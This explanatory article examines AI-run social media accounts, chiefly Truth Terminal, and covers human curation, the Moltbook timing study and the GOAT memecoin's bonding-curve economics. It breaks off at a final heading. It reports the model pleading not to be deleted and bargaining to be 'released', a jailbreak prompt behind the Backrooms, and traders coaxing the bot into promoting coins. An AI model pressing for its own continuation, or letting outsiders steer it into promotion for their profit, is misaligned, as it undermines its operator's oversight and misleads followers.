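# AI-run social media accounts that gathered followers and money: Truth Terminal and others

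## What is an AI-run account, and who can steer it?

Truth Terminal is an account on the social network X that Andy Ayrey, a New Zealander, set up. Its posts come from a language model, a program that produces text by predicting one word after another. In July 2024 the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen sent about $50,000 in bitcoin to an address the account had posted, according to Protos' *Marc Andreessen gave an AI agent $50,000 of bitcoin*. That October an anonymous user created a joke cryptocurrency based on the account's posts, called Goatseus Maximus, or GOAT. *Existential Conversations with Large Language Models* (2024) reports that its market value passed $500 million in little more than a week.

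An AI-run account is a social media account whose posts are written by a language model, even if people help choose or send them. The definition includes both accounts that post whatever the model produces and accounts where a person reads every draft first, because followers who see only the finished posts can't tell the difference. The operator is the person or team that sets up an account and can change or stop it. Truth Terminal's operator is Ayrey.

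### How a post gets made

Every AI-run account depends on a model that was first trained on an enormous amount of text. After that training, the model only predicts likely words. The online magazine Pirate Wires gives the example of a student who asks such a model for help with homework and gets back "I have to get it done tonight", which is a plausible next line but doesn't help. AI companies therefore train their models further to behave as assistants.

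An operator can also fine-tune a model, which means training an existing model further on a smaller set of texts to change its style and habits. In 2022 the YouTuber and machine learning researcher Yannic Kilcher fine-tuned a freely available model on over 134 million posts from the politics board of 4chan, an anonymous forum. According to *Automated Trolling*, the resulting model wrote with the same offensiveness and distrust as the board's regulars. Kilcher used it to run a few accounts on the board.

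Fine-tuning happens once, or now and then. Posting happens in a loop, and one round goes roughly like this:

1. A program puts together a prompt, which is the text that the model receives before it writes. The prompt usually holds a description of a character and some recent posts. *AgentMark* (2026), a paper on watermarking the behaviour of AI systems, prints a template for Twitter: it supplies a name and a profile, shows the model what is on the site, and asks for a probability for each of six actions, among them writing a post, following someone and doing nothing.
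2. The model produces a draft, or several. Drafts from the same prompt differ because chance plays a part in the choice of each word. A setting called temperature governs how often an unlikely word gets in.
3. Somebody or something chooses. A program can simply take the first draft. When a person does the choosing, by approving a draft, rejecting it or asking for another, that is curation.
4. A person or a program sends the chosen draft out under the account's login.
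5. Readers reply, and the program copies some of the replies into the next prompt.

The last step lets strangers influence what the account writes. Pirate Wires reports that Truth Terminal's model once wrote about a crypto token because another user had threatened to throw the AI into a bathtub with a microwave.

According to *truth terminal a reconstruction of events*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, Truth Terminal works inside an imitation of a computer's command line and posts by typing "twitter post" followed by the text. On-screen instructions that followers don't see help steer the model by warning it that it sometimes gets stuck on one thread of thought and telling it to go back to Twitter. Ayrey also told Agnew, in *Andy Ayrey on Truth Terminal, Agentic AI, and Data Commons*, that he selects among branches of the model's output, working toward those that contain something new.

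An agent is a language model that runs in a loop with tools, so it can take actions such as posting or paying. *Eliza* (Gao, Walters and colleagues, 2025) describes a free software kit for building agents that can trade cryptocurrency. The operator writes a "character file" with a backstory, traits and a posting style. Components called providers add fresh information to the prompt, including the time, market data, the contents of the agent's wallet and a boredom score that the program computes from recent messages. Other components select facts to store as the agent's memory, for use in later prompts. The model can trigger actions besides posting, including orders to buy and sell.

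It is not clear whether Truth Terminal is an agent in this sense. Ayrey wondered aloud to Agnew whether the agent was the model, the ideas in its posts or the bot, given that he was selecting the branches.

### Six points of control

A person can steer an AI-run account at six points. Different people may control different points, and an operator can give up control of one while keeping the rest.

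1. The training text. Whoever picks the texts for fine-tuning sets the account's voice and its obsessions, though not always the ones they had in mind. Ayrey wanted a model that talked like him. By Pirate Wires' account, an error in his code filled the training data with moments when something he had said made another model refuse, and what came out was a crude, attention-seeking, teenage version of him.

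2. The prompt and inputs. A person can rewrite the character description, decide which replies the model gets to see, or slip in an instruction to mention a certain product. None of this requires any training, and it takes effect with the very next post.

3. The choice of drafts. A person can keep rejecting drafts until a suitable one turns up. A rule can do the rejecting too, and then the person who wrote the rule is steering in absentia. Ayrey built a filter that cut down Truth Terminal's exchanges about crypto, and he mentioned to Pirate Wires "the stuff that I don't let Truth Terminal tweet".

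4. The login. Anyone with the password, or with the access key that programs use in its place, can post text that no model wrote. This has been a live problem on Moltbook, a forum that opened in January 2026 for AI agents only. Li (2026), in *The Moltbook Illusion*, recounts how the news site 404 Media found that the forum's exposed back end let people post directly as any agent.

5. The wallet keys. A wallet is a cryptocurrency account, and whoever holds its secret key controls the money. An operator can keep the key, or can build it into the program so that the model's commands move funds. When Andreessen's bitcoin arrived, the Daily Dot wrote that he had sent it to the bot "or to Ayrey", and found it unclear how the model was using the wallet, if it was using it at all. Whoever did control the wallet soon moved most of the money through a series of others.

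6. The power to edit or stop the program. A person with this power can swap the model for a different one, add a filter or pull the plug. Protos reports that Ayrey modifies Truth Terminal's code and could terminate it at any moment. Gao and colleagues present the same power as a selling point of Eliza, which they describe as an ordinary program "under the full control of its user".

This last power largely includes the first three. An operator who has given up curation but can still edit the program can resume curating at any time, so the account stays independent only while the operator chooses not to intervene. But editing the program can't open a wallet whose key somebody else holds or restore an account that the platform has suspended.

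A person can steer an AI-run account without writing any of its posts. Suppose Marta starts an account called Lighthouse Keeper, using a model she fine-tuned on sea stories. Every morning the model writes forty drafts, and Marta posts one unedited. On average, two of the forty mention Foghorn, a joke coin of which she owns a great deal. She always posts one that mentions it, and if none do, she asks for another batch. After a hundred days, all hundred posts mention Foghorn, although only 5% of the model's drafts did. Marta can truthfully tell a journalist that she wrote none of the posts, but she chose every one. She also keeps the wallet key and decides when to sell.

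Now suppose that Marta goes away for the next hundred days and leaves a program to post the first draft each morning. About five posts mention the coin. She still has some influence, because the sea stories were her idea and the prompt is hers, but she no longer uses the third point of control, since nobody is picking the posts. "An AI wrote all of it" and "a human set it up" are both true of both periods, so neither description captures this change.

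### How many accounts look like Marta's?

Posting times on Moltbook allow a rough estimate of how many agents act without human prompting. Software wakes the agents on a timer, typically every four hours or more, to browse the forum and perhaps post. Li reasoned that an agent left to its timer should post at fairly even intervals, and that prompts from a person would make the intervals less regular. Li tested this on 9,838 agents with at least five posts each, counting an agent as autonomous if the standard deviation of the gaps between its posts was less than half the average gap, and as human-influenced if it was more than the average gap. On this test, 15.3% of the agents were autonomous and 54.8% human-influenced, with the rest in between. Li also traced six phenomena that had gone viral from the forum, such as claims of consciousness and a new religion, and found that none began with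 a clearly autonomous agent.

The best support for those percentages comes from a security breach that took Moltbook offline for about 44 hours, after which operators had to reconnect their agents by hand. Of the agents that posted in the first six hours after the restart, 87.7% had irregular timing, compared with 36.9% overall. This is good evidence that irregular agents had attentive operators, but weaker evidence that the operators were responsible for any particular post.

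The timing test can also err in both directions. It will class an account as autonomous if the operator writes an advertisement into the prompt and leaves the timer running, a possibility Li acknowledges. And an agent that nobody touches may sometimes wake up without posting because the model rates nothing as worth posting. A simple calculation shows that if this happens at random more than a quarter of the time, the gaps between posts become too uneven for the autonomous class, though random skipping alone would normally put the agent in the middle group, not the human-influenced one. So the 15.3% figure could well be too low, and the 54.8% figure is more reliable. The test also covers only one of the ways Marta might steer the account.

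### Coins, and what their prices mean

GOAT is a memecoin, a cryptocurrency token based on a joke or trend, with no business or asset behind it. Anonymous users can create memecoins on sites such as pump.fun, where GOAT began. Protos reports that neither Ayrey nor Truth Terminal created it.

The large figures in stories about memecoins are nearly always market capitalisations, which are the last traded price of a token times the number of tokens. If there are a billion Foghorn coins and the latest buyer paid 30 cents for a single coin, the market capitalisation is $300 million, even if nobody else wants one.

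Holders could usually cash out a much smaller sum. How much depends on liquidity, the money available to buy a token at or near its current price. If everyone willing to pay about 30 cents has $200,000 between them, Marta can sell only a fiftieth of her $10 million worth of Foghorn at that price. She would have to offer the rest for less and less.

Descriptions of Truth Terminal often blur token value and cash. The LessWrong reconstruction cites over $1 billion "worth of $GOAT" in circulation, and Agnew writes that some consider the system the first AI millionaire, because the tokens allocated to it were worth over a million dollars. Both figures are token valuations and don't show how much money anyone could have taken out.

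### Bots, virtual influencers and fake crowds

Automated and fictional accounts are much older than language models. A scheduled bot posts lines from a list or fills in a template with data such as the day's weather, so its operator can roughly predict what it will post. A virtual influencer is a fictional person, often with a computer-generated face, for whom a team of humans writes the captions. If the team has a language model write them instead, the account becomes AI-run, and its followers may never notice.

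Covert networks of fake personas also differ in that they deceive people about who is speaking and how many speakers there are. *Detecting and Tracking the Spread of Astroturf Memes in Microblog Streams* (2010) traced bursts of activity around one conservative hashtag on Twitter to two accounts controlled by one user, who had sent over 41,000 tweets by posting the same messages from both. The practice continues, if Lorenz and Johnston are right. In *A Pro-AI Super PAC’s Secret Meme Sockpuppets*, they link an American political fund that favours the AI industry to several meme accounts that ridiculed its opponents. A covert network's accounts can also be AI-run, if a language model writes their posts. Truth Terminal, by contrast, was a single account whose followers had been told that a model was writing.

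### Two open questions

They had heard less consistent descriptions of Ayrey's part. On 20 October 2024, a note written for X's crowd-sourced fact-checking programme described the bot's content as "curated and posted by its human creator" (Birdwatch Archive, 2024). Two days later, Horowitz and Andreessen (2024), in *Truth Terminal*, presented the account as an autonomous chatbot that generates its content independently. Neither source is ideal, because Andreessen had given the $50,000 and the anonymous note relied on press coverage. But the two descriptions are compatible, since Marta's first hundred days show that a model can write without help while a person decides what to post.

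What these accounts' success shows depends heavily on how much people steered them, and at which of the six points. If a model attracted followers and a fortune with nobody choosing its posts, that is evidence about what AI agents can do in the world. But if a talented showman chose the posts, the success is mostly evidence about the showman and about people who buy memecoins. Protos took the latter view while GOAT's price was still rising, and credited the whole affair to Ayrey's gift for storytelling.

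## How was Truth Terminal made, and how did it win its first followers and $50,000?

Truth Terminal grew out of an earlier experiment in which Ayrey left two chatbots to talk to each other. In early 2024 he had begun having long conversations with Claude 3 Opus, then a new model from the AI company Anthropic. According to Pirate Wires, he would raise a subject Claude readily discussed, such as consciousness, sex or disappearing into the void, and then gently push for more. The replies got stranger the further he went. These conversations took up his evenings, so he automated them.

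### The Infinite Backrooms

Ayrey set up two copies of Claude 3 Opus to talk to each other indefinitely, with each copy's output becoming the other's next input and no human steering the conversation. He gave one a prompt full of ideas about self-awareness and consciousness. He gave the other a prompt that made it imitate a computer, based on a jailbreak then popular among AI hobbyists. A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to bypass the safeguards its makers trained into it.

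He put the logs on a website, the Infinite Backrooms, and announced it on X on 19 March 2024. The announcement had more than 1,500 likes by October, according to Know Your Meme, an online encyclopedia of internet jokes, though some may have come after Truth Terminal made its creator famous.

The site collected some 9,000 conversations. Ayrey told Pirate Wires that about a third of them arrived at ideas from Hinduism, Taoism and Buddhism, and that the two copies of Claude sometimes acted out the death of the ego or tried to fuse and finish each other's sentences. In one conversation, they made up a religion about Goatse, a shock image from the early web of a man stretching his anus wide open. Their "Goatse Gospels" claimed that anyone who saw and understood the picture would gain deep insight into existence. The text included the phrase "THE GREAT GOATSE OF GNOSIS" ("gnosis" is ancient Greek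 for knowledge). According to brainwormsusa, a Substack newsletter, Ayrey and his friends on X loved the phrase and made it a running joke.

People therefore helped the religion succeed from the start. The machines wrote the gospel, but they also wrote thousands of other strange conversations that never became famous. Somebody reading through all 9,000 would probably find one worth repeating, and Ayrey and his friends repeated this one.

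Ayrey wrote a paper about the episode and shared it online without formally publishing it. According to Ettinger's Daily Dot report, *Is an AI that developed its own meme-based religion about to become ...*, the paper argues that language models produce ideas so fast that they will reach new world views far sooner than people would, and that their religious inventions might "break human cognitive and cultural constraints". The goatse religion is weak evidence for this, because it joins an old joke to an old heresy, and Ayrey told Pirate Wires that it reminded him of the mock religions of 4chan. It is better evidence for the more modest claim that text nobody planned can catch on with people. Ayrey's October 2024 description of Truth Terminal as "a study in memetic contagion" is closer to this second claim.

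### Training a copy of Ayrey

Ayrey next planned to fine-tune a model on his exchanges with Claude, creating a clone of himself that would carry on the conversation forever in his place. He used Llama, a model that Meta lets anyone download and alter, as the base.

The coding error that Pirate Wires described oversampled the messages that Claude had refused, meaning they appeared in the training data more often than Ayrey had actually sent them. Suppose, for illustration, that Ayrey had sent Claude 1,000 messages and Claude had refused 50. If the code copied each refused message 40 times and every other message once, the training data would hold 2,950 messages, about two thirds of them refused ones. A model fine-tuned on this data would learn to write like someone who mostly asks for things that a well-behaved chatbot won't do.

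The messages that Claude refused were also Ayrey's crudest and most provocative. Pirate Wires gives the example of a request for goatse memes featuring minions. As a result of selecting the refusals, earnest and reflective messages, which Claude answered, became a minority. That would produce roughly the voice that Truth Terminal has. The explanation is plausible, but it rests on Ayrey's word.

Soon after Ayrey switched the model on, it wrote that it didn't want to be deleted. In the exchange that brainwormsusa reproduces, he had asked how it felt, and it mentioned "a little bit of a sting in my heart" at the thought that he would probably delete it when he had finished playing. The coding error probably didn't cause this, since Claude had no obvious reason to refuse messages about the fear of deletion. But Ayrey had spent months talking to Claude about consciousness. And language models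 are good at playing whatever part a question suggests, as brainwormsusa points out, including a sentient machine that wants its rights.

Ayrey told Agnew that the training data came to "maybe 500 megabytes". That is tiny compared with the text used to train a base model, but far too much for one man's side of a chat. At about six bytes per English word, it is over 80 million words, which would take a person typing 5,000 words a day about 45 years to write. Either the faulty code copied Ayrey's messages many times, or most of the data was something else, such as Claude's long replies.

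Andreessen listed different training material on his podcast in October 2024. ChainCatcher's *a16z Talks GOAT* (2024) prints an English version of the episode, but its exact wording is unreliable because it has evidently been translated into another language and back; it renders "goatse" as "gochi". The gist is that Ayrey first trained the model on himself, then added material on internet culture and the theory of memes, along with works by the philosopher Jean Baudrillard, the media theorist Marshall McLuhan and, Andreessen believed, the philosopher Nick Land. The books may well have been included, but they wouldn't fill the space either, because a long book takes up only about a megabyte.

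### Which model was it?

The sources agree that Truth Terminal is a Llama model, except for Know Your Meme's picture captions, which call it a Claude bot, probably through confusion with the Backrooms. Agnew and Andreessen both say the model has 70 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), but neither gives the version.

Brainwormsusa and DL News' *Marc Andreessen distances himself from obscene memecoin GOAT after $300m surge*, from October 2024, both name the version as Llama 3.1. Both appeared months after the account's first posts, and neither gives the date Ayrey installed it. He could have switched Llama versions over the summer without any follower noticing. It is therefore reasonable to think the account ran on Llama 3.1 in October, but it is uncertain which version wrote the posts that won over Andreessen in July.

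### Onto X

After the model generated a request not to be deleted, Ayrey decided, as he later told a podcast, to "play the role of the gullible AI researcher" who is persuaded to follow a language model's instructions. He put the model in chatrooms with other AIs, let it play video games, and gave it access to its old conversations and, later, its old tweets.

Access to old text probably shaped the character more than the rest did. A language model on its own keeps nothing from one conversation to the next. If a program puts the model's earlier posts back into the prompt, the model will tend to continue in the same voice and on the same subjects, and a joke that appears once is likely to recur. ChainCatcher's version of the podcast also emphasizes this memory.

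Know Your Meme dates Truth Terminal's first X post, "hello I am online and ready to dispense truths," to 17 June 2024. *Billionaire Marc Andreessen Gives An Artificial Intelligence LLM $50,000* (Walker, 2024), written on 10 July, when anyone could still check the date, also puts the account's start in mid-June. Pirate Wires dates both the training and the account to July 2024, which is too late.

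The account began by posting philosophical musings. It also posted sexual jokes, mostly crude ones. Some posts were bleak, including one from mid-October 2024 that described a recurring nightmare of being the last person on earth, with no conflict left, "just endless, grinding tedium". Others described what the account would do with money and often mentioned forests. Andreessen recalled its plan to buy a server farm in lush woodland and live beside a stream.

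Walker reports that the first followers were AI enthusiasts and supporters of effective accelerationism, a movement that wants AI development to go faster. The account answered journalists as well as people who replied to its posts. When Know Your Meme asked about its plans for Andreessen's money, it replied that it would make Ayrey sing silly songs about goatse and then get him elected prime minister of New Zealand, with a chance of success above 50%. Away from X, Ayrey put the model into the Backrooms with the Claudes, where one Claude told it off for constantly bringing up goatse. Ayrey supervised the account's output by choosing which drafts to post.

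Accounts differ on how goatse got into the model. Ayrey told Pirate Wires that the model favored the Goatse Gospels as soon as he turned it on, which would mean that they came from the training text. DL News reports that the bot began posting about goatse after Ayrey showed it his paper. Know Your Meme credits the model's conversations with the Claudes in the Backrooms. These explanations could all be true, since Ayrey controlled the training text, the prompt and which models it talked to. Know Your Meme dates the account's first goatse post to 7 July, almost three weeks after the account opened. The delay fits slightly better with Ayrey having introduced goatse later, but he may also have held back earlier drafts that mentioned it.

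### The negotiation

The next day, 8 July, Andreessen shared a post by Ayrey about what Truth Terminal would do with $5 million and added "FREE @truth_terminal". The account replied with its plan for the money, and later that day posted that the two of them were discussing "buying me and releasing me".

International Business Times' *Permissionless Funding*, which came out the same week, follows the thread from there. The account declined to be bought and asked instead for a "mandate" that its intentions should be respected. Andreessen answered that he thought it had wanted to buy him. It had at first, came the reply, but it would now prefer an arrangement that obliged him to release it, or something equally good, as open source. Andreessen then proposed a grant instead of an investment and asked what the bot needed. It gave him a list:

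- a CPU "to call my own", with no price attached;
- $10,000 to $15,000 for "AI tunings", which Ettinger takes to mean more fine-tuning;
- $20,000 to $30,000 for "financial security", in case something impaired its ability to make money;
- a stipend of unstated size for its creator, as "a token of appreciation".

The two priced items come to between $30,000 and $45,000, which left $5,000 to $20,000 for the processor and for Ayrey. The budget was not very serious. A model with 70 billion parameters normally runs on graphics chips and would be very slow on an ordinary CPU, so the request for a processor looks more like something from a story about a computer.

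The account also announced that it would launch a crypto token and sell it only to people who had engaged with the account enough. It said this would ensure that only people with a real interest in its growth could sabotage it later. Andreessen called the terms acceptable, asked for a Bitcoin address, and sent 0.866 bitcoin, worth just over $50,000. Walker dates the payment to the evening of 9 July and International Business Times dates it to 10 July, a difference that time zones may explain.

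Andreessen later said he first thought of sending a term sheet, the document that opens a venture investment, but decided against it because this was a random bot with no coherent business plan. There is another reason in the July thread, where the account had just refused to be bought. Because a grant gave him no stake in whatever came next, he could say in October, when the GOAT coin took off, that he owned none of it and had nothing to do with it. At the time, he described the payment as a personal, unconditional research grant "to @truth_terminal and its creator @AndyAyrey".

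Andreessen was accurate in naming both recipients, and on the podcast he said more plainly that paying the bot was in practice the same as paying Ayrey. The well-known story of a billionaire bargaining with a machine is half right, because a language model wrote the messages but Ayrey sent them, and Andreessen knew that the money would go to a person.

### Where his memory and the July reports part ways

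Some of the chronology in the podcast is wrong. In ChainCatcher's version, Andreessen says the account had been active on X for eight or nine months by late October, when it had been active for four. This may be a translation error, or he may have been counting from the Backrooms. He also recalls finding the account in late spring and messaging Ayrey privately for a few months to work out whether it was real, during which Ayrey sent him logs of the model's conversations. But the account opened on 17 June, about three weeks before he paid, so most of the checking must have come after the payment unless he had already been in touch with Ayrey about the Backrooms.

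A second, more important discrepancy concerns when Truth Terminal first planned a token. The episode's official page, by Horowitz and Andreessen, states that the funding "sparked Truth Terminal's ambition to launch its own token". But International Business Times reported that the account announced its token plan in the thread itself, before Andreessen asked for an address. Walker, writing for Know Your Meme the day after the payment, also noted several references to a token or memecoin about goatse, and his headline mentioned the memecoin. The ambition therefore predated the funding. Andreessen paid for what he called research, but anyone who read the thread could see that a token was among the plans.

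That plan isn't strong evidence of determination, though. In the same few days the account posted that it must be protected from "tokenisation", because it was "a being, of sorts". Language models contradict themselves easily, and a reader in July could have found posts to support either view.

### The wallet and the money

Ayrey confirmed in July that he had created the Bitcoin wallet, according to DL News. Andreessen told the story behind it on the podcast. The model had begun to write as though it had an "exocortex", an outside brain connected to the internet that could carry out tasks for it. This imaginary exocortex included a Bitcoin wallet. Ayrey played along and started building the parts one at a time, including a real wallet.

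The model's fiction became true because a human was willing to act at each step. The model wrote that it had a wallet, and Ayrey made one. It wrote that it needed funds, and Andreessen sent some. Andreessen said that Ayrey gave the model access to the wallet, but Ettinger reported in October that Ayrey was only then planning to let it see the balance and act on it, so any access it had in July must have been slight. After the payment, Conor Grogan, a director at the crypto exchange Coinbase, offered to help the bot generate a wallet securely.

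According to Andreessen, the model could write jokes but not make pictures, so it agreed to pay Ayrey $1,000 of the grant to connect it to an image generator. He said this left $49,000, and that the bot then began posting visual memes. If his account is right, the bot's first known purchase paid Ayrey for his own work, with money from a wallet he had made.

According to Walker, the other $49,000 was meant for computing costs, upgrades, a server on the chat service Discord and wages for human helpers. Several accounts asked for jobs in the replies. The posts describing these plans don't show whether the money was spent that way. Ettinger found that most of the bitcoin had moved on through other wallets by October, but a transfer between wallets can be a payment or just the same owner using a new address.

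### What the patron was worth

According to Ayrey, as reported by brainwormsusa, the account had "about 40 followers" when Andreessen found it. Pirate Wires also places him among the account's first few dozen followers. Later follower counts are much larger.

| When | Followers | Who gives the figure |
|---|---|---|
| Between mid-June and early July 2024 | about 40 | Ayrey, in brainwormsusa |
| July 2024, around the grant | 8,000 to 8,500 | Pirate Wires; a Backrooms log in Ettinger |
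| Mid-October 2024 | 63,400 | Ettinger |
| 2025 | about 250,000 | Pirate Wires |

The July row depends on how we read Pirate Wires, which reports that the account reached 8,000 followers in its first week online. Taken literally, that would be June, well before the grant. But Pirate Wires also places the negotiation with Andreessen in that week, and the negotiation took place in July, so "first week" most likely means the week of the grant. The log in Ettinger supports this reading, because in it Truth Terminal mentions 8,500 followers and having "just" received $50,000.

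On this reading, the following grew about two-hundredfold in a few weeks at most, and Andreessen is the obvious cause. Within days, several news sites had covered the story with his name in the headlines. By October, the account's first post had 40 likes, while its 8 July post about the talks with Andreessen had 400. Some growth would surely have come anyway, since the posts were funny and Ayrey knew people who liked this kind of thing, but they had attracted only about 40 followers before Andreessen came along. Still, others would presumably have found the posts as funny as he did sooner or later, so part of his effect may have been to speed up the growth.

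Yet 8,500 is only about 3% of the quarter of a million followers the account had by 2025. Nearly all the rest came after July, probably most of them because of the coin. Even the 63,400 is hard to interpret, because Ettinger took that count in the week GOAT became news. It includes both people who had found the account over the summer and people who had come for the coin a day or two earlier. A count from the first days of October would separate the two groups and show how many followers the posts attracted without the coin, after Andreessen's initial help.

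Andreessen's $50,000 also helped draw attention to GOAT. DL News traces the coin's take-off to a post on 15 October by AI Notkilleveryoneism Memes, an X account known for alarming takes on AI. The post began by saying that Andreessen had sent an AI agent $50,000 in bitcoin "to help it escape into the wild". By then, Andreessen was insisting that he had only been supporting independent research, but he had started the joke about escape himself when he wrote "FREE @truth_terminal" in July.

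## How did the posts lead to a coin worth hundreds of millions, and how much of that was money?

Truth Terminal gave the GOAT coin its name and later endorsed it, but other people created it, bought it and got the account to promote it. Some of them had wanted a coin since July, when the account announced that it would sell a token only to people who engaged with it enough. Squiffs reports in *Sentient AI Agent Funded by Marc Andreessen Adopts its Own Memecoin* that users responded by "farming" interactions with the account, presumably to qualify. The farming slowed before October, but it means that part of the audience was there for a chance to make money.

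### From a post to a coin

Shortly before the coin appeared, the account was writing about "a new species of goatse" that it called Goatseus Maximus. *Existential Conversations with Large Language Models* quotes the account's promise to "keep writing about it until I manifest it into existence". On 10 October 2024, an anonymous person created a coin with that name on the website pump.fun. *Goatseus Maximus*, a page on the price-tracking site CoinGecko, gives the creator's username as @EZX7c1. McGrath (2024), in *Solana soars 19% thanks to an AI memecoin frenzy*, credits "an anonymous developer known as Pump.fun", confusing the developer with the website.

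Someone then tagged the account in a post about the coin, which could put the coin's name into the model's next prompt. Squiffs reports that traders who had already bought GOAT coaxed the bot into discussing it to draw attention to their investment. Ayrey said that "100% of all of its probability branches right now are coin shilling", meaning that every continuation he looked at promoted the coin, and that he would have to rethink how mentions worked.

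The account later posted "I endorse the $GOAT token on Solana". Solana is the blockchain that pump.fun runs on. Blockworks' *An absurdist AI bot sparked a viral memecoin. Welcome to the future?* calls this an "apparently independent choice". That is hard to reconcile with Squiffs' version of events, in which people who stood to profit had been filling the model's input with the coin's name, which would make the model more likely to write about it.

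The bot therefore did not launch the coin. GOAT also wasn't the coin that the account had planned in July, since anyone could buy it without engaging with the account. Truth Terminal probably couldn't have launched GOAT unaided. Later in the month of the launch, Blockworks' *GOAT is no longer Truth Terminal's largest holding* reported that it was still unclear whether the bot would get the power to sign transactions.

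The person who did launch it took very little risk. Creating a coin on pump.fun takes minutes and costs a few dollars, and Mancino (2025), in *The Memecoin Phenomenon*, counted as many as 69,046 new pump.fun coins in a single day that autumn. With so many people looking for names, someone will probably make a coin out of any catchy name that a popular account keeps repeating, whether or not the account's owner wants one. The idea of an AI memecoin wasn't new. Squiffs mentions Turbo, a coin from May 2023 that its promoters said an AI had designed, with a market capitalisation of $481 million when GOAT appeared.

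### The rise and the fall

GOAT was worth about $150 million within four days. DL News attributed the surge to a 15 October post about Andreessen's grant, but the coin had already risen from almost nothing by then, so the post can explain only the later part of the increase.

The table below shows GOAT's market capitalisation from that point on. Almost exactly a billion GOAT tokens exist, so a price of $1 means a market capitalisation of $1 billion. The peak figure comes from CoinMarketCap's *Goatseus Maximus price*; Fortune (2024) rounds it to $1.3 billion.

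| When | Market capitalisation | Who gives the figure |
|---|---|---|
| 10 October 2024, at launch | about $4,000 | Squiffs |
| Soon after the endorsement | $19 million | Squiffs |
| The week after the endorsement | just under $300 million | Blockworks |
| Little more than a week after launch | over $500 million | *Existential Conversations with Large Language Models* |
| 24 October 2024 | $722 million | McGrath |
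| 17 November 2024, the peak | about $1.36 billion | CoinMarketCap |
| 19 December 2024 | $510 million | Fortune |
| April 2026 | $18.9 million | CoinMarketCap |
| October 2026 | $14.1 million | CoinGecko |

The endorsement surely helped, but these figures can't show how much, because the account's posts, the traders' own promotion and the press coverage all came within days of one another and each encouraged the others. Blockworks quotes Ayrey on one reason for this, which is that a coin "creates an extra incentive to spread a meme far and wide". Someone who owns 50,000 GOAT has a reason to keep repeating a joke about goatse that they might otherwise repeat only once.

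### The bonding curve

A new coin has no market, so pump.fun provides one with a program that sells tokens at a price set by a formula called the bonding curve. Each purchase raises the price (Marino, Naviglio and colleagues, 2026, *Predicting the success of new crypto-tokens*).

The program makes a billion tokens, puts 793.1 million of them up for sale on the curve and keeps back 206.9 million for later. It also tracks an amount of SOL, Solana's own currency, called *x*, and an amount of tokens, called *y*. *x* starts at 30 SOL and *y* at 1,073 million tokens. Nobody has deposited the 30 SOL, and 279.9 million of the tokens don't exist, but these starting amounts set the opening price, which is *x* divided by *y*. After that, the only rule is that *x* times *y* must stay the same.

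Suppose, ignoring fees, that three people each spend 10 SOL, one after another. The first purchase raises *x* from 30 to 40, so *y* has to fall to about 805 million, and the buyer gets the difference, 268 million tokens. The second buyer gets 161 million and the third gets 107 million. By then *x* has doubled and *y* has halved, so the price is four times what it was at the start. *Resisting Manipulative Bots in Meme Coin Copy Trading* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2026) points out that the curve therefore penalises late buyers whatever anyone thinks of the coin.

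When traders have put in 85 SOL, the coin "graduates". The program moves the 85 SOL and the 206.9 million reserved tokens to an exchange, where trading continues from the same price, almost 15 times the opening one.

Marino and colleagues describe the curve as it stood in September 2025, but their description fits GOAT's launch a year earlier very well. The opening price implies a market capitalisation of about 28 SOL before anyone had bought the coin. At about $147 per SOL, the mid-October 2024 price in McGrath's figures, that is about $4,100, close to the $4,000 that Squiffs reports.

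On the same assumptions, GOAT graduated at about $60,000, with only about $12,500 of traders' money behind it. Mancino gives somewhat higher round figures for pump.fun coins that autumn: $100,000 and $17,000. Either way, a sum that would buy a used car bought 79% of all the GOAT there would ever be. At the November peak, those tokens had a paper value of more than a billion dollars. (Many of the early buyers will have sold long before that.)

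Very few coins graduate. In September 2025, about one in 150 new pump.fun coins did. In the last quarter of 2024, the daily rate never reached 2%, by Mancino's count. Marino and colleagues also found that the coins most likely to graduate were those that took in their SOL quickly, through few trades. Among coins already some way along the curve, those with bot-like trading were less likely to graduate. A post by a well-known account could plausibly bring in SOL quickly and through few trades, because it sends many people to the same coin at once, some of them ready to spend a lot.

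### Why $300 million isn't $300 million

After graduation a coin trades in a pool, which works by the same multiplication rule but contains real tokens and real money. For example, Marta's joke coin, Foghorn, has a billion tokens at $0.30 each, so its market capitalisation is $300 million. Its pool holds 10 million tokens and $3 million.

Marta now sells 2 million tokens, worth $600,000 at the latest price. Her sale brings the pool to 12 million tokens. The product of its tokens and dollars has to stay at 30 trillion, so the pool must keep $2.5 million, and Marta gets the other $500,000. The new price is $2.5 million divided by 12 million tokens, or about $0.21.

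That price applies to all one billion tokens, including those whose owners did not trade, so the market capitalisation has dropped by about $92 million, to about $208 million. Marta took out half a million dollars, and nobody received the rest of the $92 million because it had never existed as money.

If all the other holders had sold along with Marta, the result would have been much worse. The 990 million tokens outside the pool have a paper value of $297 million, but selling all of them into the original pool would bring in about $2.97 million, or one cent on the dollar, because the pool held only $3 million.

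The same arithmetic applies to buying. Someone who spends $500,000 on Foghorn from the original pool lifts the price to about $0.41 and the market capitalisation to $408 million. A headline that a coin has "gained $108 million" can therefore be true when one person has spent $500,000.

GOAT was easier to sell in late 2024 than it is now, because new buyers kept arriving then. In April 2026 CoinMarketCap put its liquidity at 7.64% of its market capitalisation, or about $1.4 million. If that figure counts both the GOAT tokens and the money in the trading pools, as such figures often do, only about half of it is money.

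### Why strangers gave tokens to a chatbot

Anyone who knows a wallet's address can send tokens to it without the owner's consent. GOAT's supporters got Truth Terminal to give them a wallet address and sent nearly two million GOAT to it, according to Blockworks. Other people then sent their own coins, and by late October the wallet held more than 300 kinds, most with no real value.

Sending tokens to a famous bot was cheap advertising. Suppose a stranger owns 100 million tokens of a new coin that last traded at a hundredth of a cent. They are worth $10,000 on paper, but nobody is buying. He sends 10 million of them to the bot. If the bot mentions the coin and the price rises tenfold, his remaining 90 million tokens go from $9,000 to $90,000 on paper, and he may find a buyer. If the bot never mentions the coin, he has lost 10 million tokens that he couldn't sell.

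The gift can promote a coin even if the bot writes nothing. Blockworks compares the wallet to a billboard, since people who looked up its contents would see the new coin listed next to GOAT. But senders mainly hoped the bot would post about their coin, and Blockworks describes many entrepreneurs and influencers trying to nudge the account to do so.

The strangest gift was a coin called SCOOP. Fans had searched the logs of the two Claudes and found a passage in which a character called Tim plans a coin and wants to hold half the supply. Somebody made the coin and sent Tim's half to Truth Terminal. One morning those tokens were worth over $7 million on paper, several times as much as the GOAT. They had fallen to $4.4 million when Blockworks wrote about them later that day.

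### Following the money

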